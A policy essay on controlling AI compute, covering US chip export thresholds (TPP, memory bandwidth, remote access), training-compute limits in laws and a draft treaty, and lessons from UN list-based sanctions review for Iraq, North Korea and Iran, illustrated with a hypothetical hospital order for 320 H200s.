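Nvidia then made the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a trained model is generating text because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or data-exchange speeds. The government began granting licences that August.

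The same thing happened with gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has a TPP of about 5,300, so in China Nvidia sold a slightly slower version with a TPP of about 4,700.

None of this broke the rules. A supplier can use a published threshold to classify a product without asking anyone, but a designer can also use it to see which features to reduce and which to leave alone.

### The 2026 limits for China

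In January 2026 the US government added a limit on memory bandwidth, this time to relax its policy. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to export these chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a licence, but BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

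| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's score, taken from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, is only 1 per cent below the limit. BIS also names the chip as an example of what qualifies, so officials evidently fitted this threshold to products already on sale. According to the rule's summary, the policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, which should stop manufacturers from designing new chips to fit the threshold.

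BIS also wrote the definition of memory bandwidth to make evasion harder. A manufacturer must count all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, wherever those chips are, unless it has already counted that traffic as data exchange with other chips.

The exporter must meet several other conditions. The total TPP of a product that it ships to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and must list certain customers who will use the chips remotely, including those in China. Tom's Hardware argues that the rule restricts smaller manufacturers more than Nvidia and AMD. The volume condition would do this, because a company with few American customers can send very little to China.

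Critics of the rule doubt that the United States can sell older chips to China without losing newer ones. IFP calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which use the same kind of memory. The delayed B200s would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the exported H200s. This estimate assumes that memory manufacturers cannot increase supply at all, so it is close to a worst case. In principle, the certification about American orders should also prevent such delays, but that depends largely on whether BIS can tell when an exporter's claim is wrong.

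### What a limit on each chip misses

A buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, slightly more than one H100. Nvidia had considered selling China the B30A, a weaker version of its B300. IFP estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth.

BIS can consider quantity when it reviews a licence application. Applicants must submit a purchase order and state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. But a buyer of chips below the thresholds doesn't need a licence, however many it orders.

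The industry complains that the thresholds are too low. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide in 2025. SIA argued that the rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including consumer products and older chips, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. BIS never enforced the rule, but the objection also applies to 3A090.a, because its threshold of 4,800 has not changed since 2022 and the fastest gaming cards now exceed it.

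### Rented computing

For years a Chinese company could use chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install H200s and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

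In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS then used its existing powers to issue *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order, but it applies to ordinary AI chips. BIS said in its press release (2026) that the rule aims to align the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

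The new threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than this amount to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between connected sites.

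BIS still regulates the sale or transfer of the chips and has not redefined renting as an export, but it now considers who will use the chips afterwards. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence once it passes the threshold. Data centres already past the threshold have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

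The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, so an operator needs to know who its customer is and what the customer is using the chips for. A Chinese company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, although it would then struggle to combine them for a single large training run.

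BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

### Limits on the size of a cluster

The United States has also had a limit on whole computing systems since 2022. That year's rule defines a "supercomputer" as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (quoted in KPMG, 2022). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Around 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit limit.

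The AI Diffusion Rule would have set limits for entire countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the standard quota at 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, has drafted a treaty with a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that international inspectors monitor every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, and that owners be required to keep such clusters in declared facilities.

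| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One chip under 3A090.a | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| Cluster in the draft treaty | 253,184 | 16 |
| Remote access under the November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 758 |
| Country quota in the rescinded Diffusion Rule | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s mainly because of how long prohibited training would take on them. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, the most the treaty would allow for training a model. A developer with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train small models but would need more than two years to train a prohibited one.

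They also considered who would be affected and what inspectors could find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals owned that many. Inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but the authors expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They admit that enforcing a limit of 16 would be hard, and that governments might still need to lower it to 8.

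Renting would not get around this limit, because inspectors would monitor the chips whoever was using them. An owner could not get around it by unplugging the cables between servers either, because chips count together if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they work on the same task. Under the Iraq list, by contrast, suppliers did not count computers on a local area network together.

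The draft is strict enough to cover some very ordinary equipment. Its definition of AI chips includes neural processing units, which many new laptops contain. Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion operations a second for its Copilot+ laptops, which gives a TPP of 320 at 8 bits. Read literally, the draft would require inspectors to monitor any office building with 800 such laptops. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely. Newer hardware also reaches the limit with fewer chips, and one standard server with eight B200s exceeds it.

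An evader could still keep fifteen H100s in each of many buildings and train a model over slower connections. The draft's memory limit is meant to make this harder, and the draft also asks governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales. The proposal acknowledges that the treaty would impose costs on industry and give up useful AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

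### Counting the operations used in training

TPP measures how fast hardware can work. Some laws instead count the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, however long that takes. For most language models, this total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The estimate is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

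| Rule or proposal | Operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Above 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| Draft treaty | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Above 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Above 10²⁶ | The developer has transparency and reporting duties |

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The developer of a model above the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to show that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

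These laws regulate a use of hardware. A company that buys 100,000 H200s has no duties under them until it trains a large enough model. In the EU, the duties apply only if the developer also places the model on the European market. Regulating use suits laws that aim to make developers careful, because the same chips can run a weather forecast or a shop's website.

A count of operations covers rented computing and many small machines, because it applies regardless of who owns the hardware or how the machines are connected. But a regulator can't read the count from a data sheet and has to rely largely on the developer's records, and the developer may finish training before anyone checks them. A limit on hardware can support a limit on training, which is why Scher and colleagues propose both. Under their assumptions about speed, a Chinese customer renting 758 H100s, just within the American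 limit, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days and 10²⁵ in about five months.

The main criticism is that the number of training operations is a poor guide to a model's danger. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models of its time with a third of the operations in the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained. They set their limit below what the best models used in 2025 to allow for better algorithms, which make models more capable for the same number of operations.

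A fixed count also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. Harithas (2025) put models such as GPT-4 at 10²⁵ and described 10²⁶, which the Diffusion Rule used to define the frontier, as a step beyond them. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

Another treaty proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

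## Applying list-based review to compute

Besides a threshold, an agreement on controlled compute needs a procedure for writing the list, comparing orders with it and deciding what happens to listed goods. UN staff worked with the Goods Review List for only about nine months, so it provides limited evidence. But the Security Council also used existing export-control lists for North Korea and Iran, and both arrangements ran for years. The suggestions for compute below are inferences from these three cases, except where a source is cited.

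### North Korea's lists

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Council adopted resolution 1718 and banned sales of goods for its weapons programmes. The Council again relied on lists that specialists had already written. The missile list, the United Nations' *2006 List of items, materials, equipment, goods and technology* (2006), was the technical annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The nuclear lists came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United Nations' *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export* also includes a chemical and biological list from November 2006 and lists of conventional dual-use goods from 2016 and 2017.

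Iraq could buy a listed item if the committee agreed, but these lists ban the items on them. With a ban, no committee has to review orders, but a ban suits only a buyer that no member of the agreement wants to supply, and few buyers of AI chips fit that description.

The North Korea lists also show how a rule that relies on another body's list can become outdated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group revises its lists, but the UN ban refers to a particular edition, so the UN has to adopt each new one. It adopted editions from 2012 and later from 2016. The newest document of any kind on the UN's page dates from October 2017, five years before BIS wrote its first entry for AI chips.

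### Iran's procurement channel

Iran's case is closer to resolution 1409, because the Council set up a procedure for approving individual sales. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which included a "procurement channel" for nuclear and dual-use goods. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel Part 1*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists defined most of what the channel covered. Exporting states also had to submit sales of unlisted goods for approval if they thought Iran could use the goods for enrichment or similar work that the deal did not allow.

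The exporting state sent the Council a proposal that named the buyer, the use and the place of use. According to EEAS's *Information on the Procurement Channel*, the Council passed it to a working group of the seven states, with a European Union official as coordinator. Iran therefore helped review its own imports, which Iraq never did. Under the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), each state had 20 working days to approve the proposal, reject it or ask for ten more days. If no state had rejected it by the thirtieth day, the group recommended approval. One rejection stopped it unless two states asked for a review and the members then agreed by consensus to let it through. Under the rules in UN Security Council (2016), the Council made the final decision, normally by consensus after at least five working days for objections.

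The group received few requests, although the Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions* had warned that their volume could place "enormous stress" on it. States had submitted 16 by mid-June 2017, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*. In one reporting period in 2018, the group reviewed 13 requests from only three states and recommended 8 for approval (UN Security Council 2018).

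The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions that August and November. Requests then fell to five in a reporting period. The Washington Institute thought the US sanctions might have deterred suppliers, because the sanctions made some sales through the channel punishable under US law, but the numbers were too small to confirm this. By May 2025 the working group had met 99 times and had no proposals to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025).

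International approval does little for a supplier if a powerful government can still punish the sale. Suppliers to Iraq faced a milder version of this problem because they also needed export licences from their own governments. In resolution 1454, the UN Security Council could only appeal to states to issue those licences quickly. An agreement on chips should therefore specify whether an approved order still needs a licence from BIS.

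### The return of the Iran sanctions

In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain declared that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of the deal and started snapback, a 30-day process to restore the earlier UN sanctions. The UN Secretariat considers those sanctions back in force since 27 September 2025, as they applied before resolution 2231, according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). China, Russia and Iran maintain that the process was invalid and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out both positions. The procurement channel, which received no new proposals in its last months, appears to be over on either view, because either the older resolutions have displaced it or the resolution that set it up has lapsed.

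Snapback was also supposed to bring back a panel of experts to report on violations. The Council has to appoint the panel by consensus, and for a year it could not do so (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. A Russian veto had already ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in March 2024 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

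So a list can remain in force, at least in the Secretariat's view, when no UN panel is monitoring compliance. If negotiators want inspectors for computing hardware, they should not make the inspectors' appointment depend on a unanimous vote every year, though the governments most worried about inspection will probably insist on such a vote.

### Writing the list

Negotiators of an agreement on compute could take their definitions from BIS entries 3A090 and 4A090. Chip companies already calculate total processing performance (TPP) for those entries, just as machine-tool companies had already classified their lathes before the Council copied the Wassenaar text. Negotiators should copy the exclusions along with the thresholds, which the drafters of the Goods Review List did not always do.

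The threshold needs to be renegotiated. Under BIS rules, a chip with a TPP above 4,800 needs a licence, which officials may well grant. If the same chip went to a committee where any member could refuse it, the threshold would work more like a ban. Wassenaar's limits became harsher in this way when the Security Council applied them to Iraq.

Who writes the list also matters. The United States wrote the BIS entries largely with China in mind, and China is unlikely to accept them unchanged in an agreement that binds both countries. In 2001 China endorsed text borrowed from the Wassenaar Arrangement without being a member, but that text restricted Iraq. A joint group of engineers could keep the BIS formula and test it on Chinese and American chips before governments argue about where to set the limit.

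### Types, thresholds and networks

The Goods Review List listed neural computers by type, an approach that could now cover ordinary phones. An agreement on compute would do better to use more than one threshold. The research group Epoch AI has built an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. According to its *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone would miss much of that growth.

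It would be a serious mistake to copy the Iraq rule against counting together computers on a local area network. Developers train large AI models on thousands of networked chips, and a rule that assessed each server separately would leave nearly all of this training unrestricted. The agreement has to count chips together if they share a site or work on the same task, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty.

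A supplier usually can't know what else the buyer owns, so the reviewing office would have to keep the running total, as OIP did for antibiotics.

### Exempt goods and small buyers

Laptops, phones, cars and game consoles all contain chips that can run AI. If the agreement did not exempt them at the start, reviewers would spend their first months reading applications for office equipment, as UNMOVIC did with applications for flour. Two of the fast-track list's conditions would also work well for compute: the goods had to match the listed description exactly, and the application could not include anything else.

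Exemptions for chips need a further condition because manufacturers can design new chips to qualify for them. BIS limited its January 2026 policy to chips already on sale, and an agreement could limit its exempt list in the same way. New chips would then need a quick technical check before joining the list.

Quantity allowances would help buyers who need only a few listed chips, such as universities. Iraq offers an encouraging but very small precedent, a gentamycin order in which only the excess needed review. An allowance for compute should be set in TPP rather than in number of chips, because the same number of chips would provide more compute as new chip models came out. It would also require a register of company ownership, because a company could otherwise get ten allowances by setting up ten subsidiaries.

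### Who decides, and what silence means

Under resolution 1409, experts classified the goods and governments decided only about listed items. This division of labour is probably the part most worth copying, and the best evidence for it is the results of re-examining the old holds. Iran's channel had no similar filter, so governments considered every proposal themselves. That was manageable with a few dozen proposals, but it would not be for chips.

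The Council wanted experts from "the broadest possible geographical base". This would be difficult for compute, since many experts on AI chips work for the companies that sell them. The agreement would need rules on conflicts of interest that the Iraq procedures, as printed in resolution 1454, did not contain.

The 661 Committee decided by consensus, so any one member could block listed goods, and the committee refused most of them. A compute agreement could instead require two or three members to object before an order is refused. Neither the 661 Committee nor Iran's working group tried this, so they provide no evidence on whether it would let dangerous orders through.

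Default approval worked fairly well in New York. It forced reviewers to act, and nothing suggests that listed goods were often approved because reviewers had missed the deadline. But the experts could pause the deadline repeatedly by asking questions. For ordinary chip orders, negotiators could keep default approval and allow only one round of questions. If reviewers miss the deadline on an order large enough to train a prohibited model, the decision should go to a higher body instead. Chips are hard to recover once a data centre has them, and wrongly approving an order that large would matter far more than delaying it.

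### Keeping the thresholds current

The Council revised the Goods Review List once, lengthening it but leaving the computer threshold unchanged. The North Korea lists have apparently not changed since 2017. In both cases a permanent member could veto any change, so the old text stayed in force whenever members disagreed. For compute, members could agree in advance on a formula that adjusts the threshold every six months, with each adjustment taking effect unless they vote to stop it.

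It is harder to say how fast the threshold should move. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

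Roodman and Bye measured what it costs to run a finished model on a question, not how much compute was used to train it. That cost falls when chips get cheaper, when software uses them better, when developers offer smaller models and when competition cuts prices. None of these means that the developer used fewer operations to train the model. A developer may even spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, because it pays for training once but pays to run the model for every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also distinguishes between these two costs.

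Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of answers falls six times as fast as the cost of computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, the cost of computing falls only about 1.5-fold a year (13 to the power of one sixth). *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a smaller fall in the cost of answers, 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to market forces and hardware as well as algorithms. It cites earlier work that found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

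If a treaty body nevertheless divided the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations by 13 each year, the limit would fall to about 6 × 10²¹ after two years. The treaty would then prohibit training runs that Scher and colleagues currently consider too small even to monitor. To adjust the limit sensibly, the body would need a separate estimate of how quickly the operations needed for a given ability are falling.

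The 13-fold figure is more relevant to allowances for running models. A hospital with a fixed number of chips can do more with them every year, but less than 13 times as much, because part of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper chips and lower prices.

### A hospital order for 320 accelerators

Suppose a company that runs twelve hospitals orders 320 Nvidia H200s, in 40 servers of eight, for a single data centre. The supplier describes them as hospital equipment. Assume the following rules:

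- The list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and any server that contains them.
- As under Section E, equipment specially designed for medical use is exempt, even if it contains listed parts.
- Each site may receive 253,184 TPP a year, equal to 16 H200s, without committee review.
- The deadlines are those of resolution 1409, and any committee member can refuse a listed item.

The office that registers the order checks that the form is complete. The experts then examine the hardware, giving little weight to the supplier's description. A bank or an AI company could use these servers as well as a hospital, so they are not specially designed for medicine. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,824, more than three times the limit, so the servers are on the list.

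Sixteen of the chips fall within the allowance, and the other 304 go to the committee. If the negotiators had given the allowance to each hospital instead of each site, it would have covered 192 chips and left 128 for the committee. Counting by site is safer here because all 320 chips will be in one building, where the company could use them together.

The supplier could ask the experts to reconsider, but it would have no new technical facts to offer. It could also replace the order with slower chips. About 2,140 of Nvidia's H20s have the same combined TPP as the original order, and none is listed. The experts would have to approve them all, though under the December 2002 procedure they would also record the suspicious quantity. An agreement could close this gap by counting all data-centre chips towards the site's total, whatever their speed.

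A cautious committee member would ask what the hospitals plan to do with the chips, because running a finished model on new scans takes much less computing than training one on the hospitals' archives. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 320 H200s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five weeks, so the member could not dismiss the order as too small to matter. An impact assessment might compare the number of scans with the number of chips and list the outside companies that would have access.

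If the answers were convincing, the committee could approve the order on condition that inspectors visit. But inspectors would learn less than they did in Iraq, where an observer could see whether a water ministry still had its truck. An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they calculated last month, or for whom, so the committee would also have to require usage records and limits on renting out the chips. It would probably refuse the order if the company rejected those terms or if the data centre belonged to an army.

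| What the supplier delivers | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 320 medical scanners, each with one H200 built in | Exempt | Approved within 4 weeks |
| 40 servers with eight H200s each | Listed, 304 chips above the allowance | Committee decides within 8 weeks, or about 25 if it asks for information |
| 2,140 H20s | Not listed | Approved within 4 weeks, with a note of the quantity |
| Nothing, because the company rents 320 H200s abroad | No application | Nobody reviews the company's use |

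### How far the comparison with Iraq holds

Iraq was a single buyer, and a supplier that skipped the procedure was not paid from the UN's escrow account. Buyers of AI chips are spread around the world and pay through ordinary banks, so a compute agreement would need a different penalty, such as cutting a supplier off from further orders.

The number of applications might be less of a problem than it seems. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If every order were for 320 chips, like the hospital company's, that would mean 2,500 orders a quarter, or about 40 each working day. UNMOVIC and the IAEA handled nearly as many with a modest staff. Other manufacturers' orders would add to the total, but many orders are far larger, which would reduce it.

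Compute is easier to control than Iraq's imports were in one respect, because only a few companies design and make the fastest AI chips, while factories in dozens of countries could make a pump for Iraq. Inspectors could count chips where they are made, before anyone can divert them.

Compute controls are weaker at borders. The UN's contract staff confirmed that goods had arrived at Iraq's crossings, but no international staff do the same for chips. Smuggling undermined the Iraq list too, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

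Chips can be used remotely, which has no real parallel in the Iraq case. A ministry could not use a water pump in another country, but the hospital company can rent chips anywhere with a good connection. The "end user" on the application form may therefore change from one hour to the next. After reviewing the sale, regulators would have to require the data centre to keep track of who its customers are, which is roughly what BIS began to do in November 2026.

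The largest difference is that China and the United States would have to consent to a list, because both have a veto in the Security Council. Iraq had no vote there, so the Council could impose one on it. Iraq also made few advanced goods of its own, whereas China makes AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, and an import list would not cover those chips. An agreement between the two countries would have to apply to what each makes and owns at home. In that respect, Iran's channel is a better model than Iraq's list, because the buyer helped to run the procedure. The channel also shows the risk of relying on consent, since it lost most of its use once one major participant withdrew.

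### The case for and against listing hardware

The argument for a list starts with AI's dependence on hardware. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing "the key to AI progress", ahead of algorithms and data. The report does not recommend controls, but if it is right, a government that limits hardware also limits the most advanced developers. Scher and colleagues draw that conclusion, partly because inspectors can find large data centres.

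Chipmakers have objected that thresholds cover mainstream products. The Iraq record gives this complaint some support, since the Goods Review List included almost any optical fibre cable. But the complaint is about low thresholds and missing exemptions, and better drafting could address much of it.

Whether to exempt gaming hardware is a harder question. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. An agreement that exempted gaming hardware would therefore let people run models at home that are about as capable as the previous year's best, but including it would mean reviewing purchases by millions of ordinary buyers.

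The finding weakens the case for controlling small numbers of chips much more than the case for controlling large clusters. Training a strong open model generally takes far more hardware than running it. A limit on large clusters could delay the next such model, but it could not affect models people have already downloaded.
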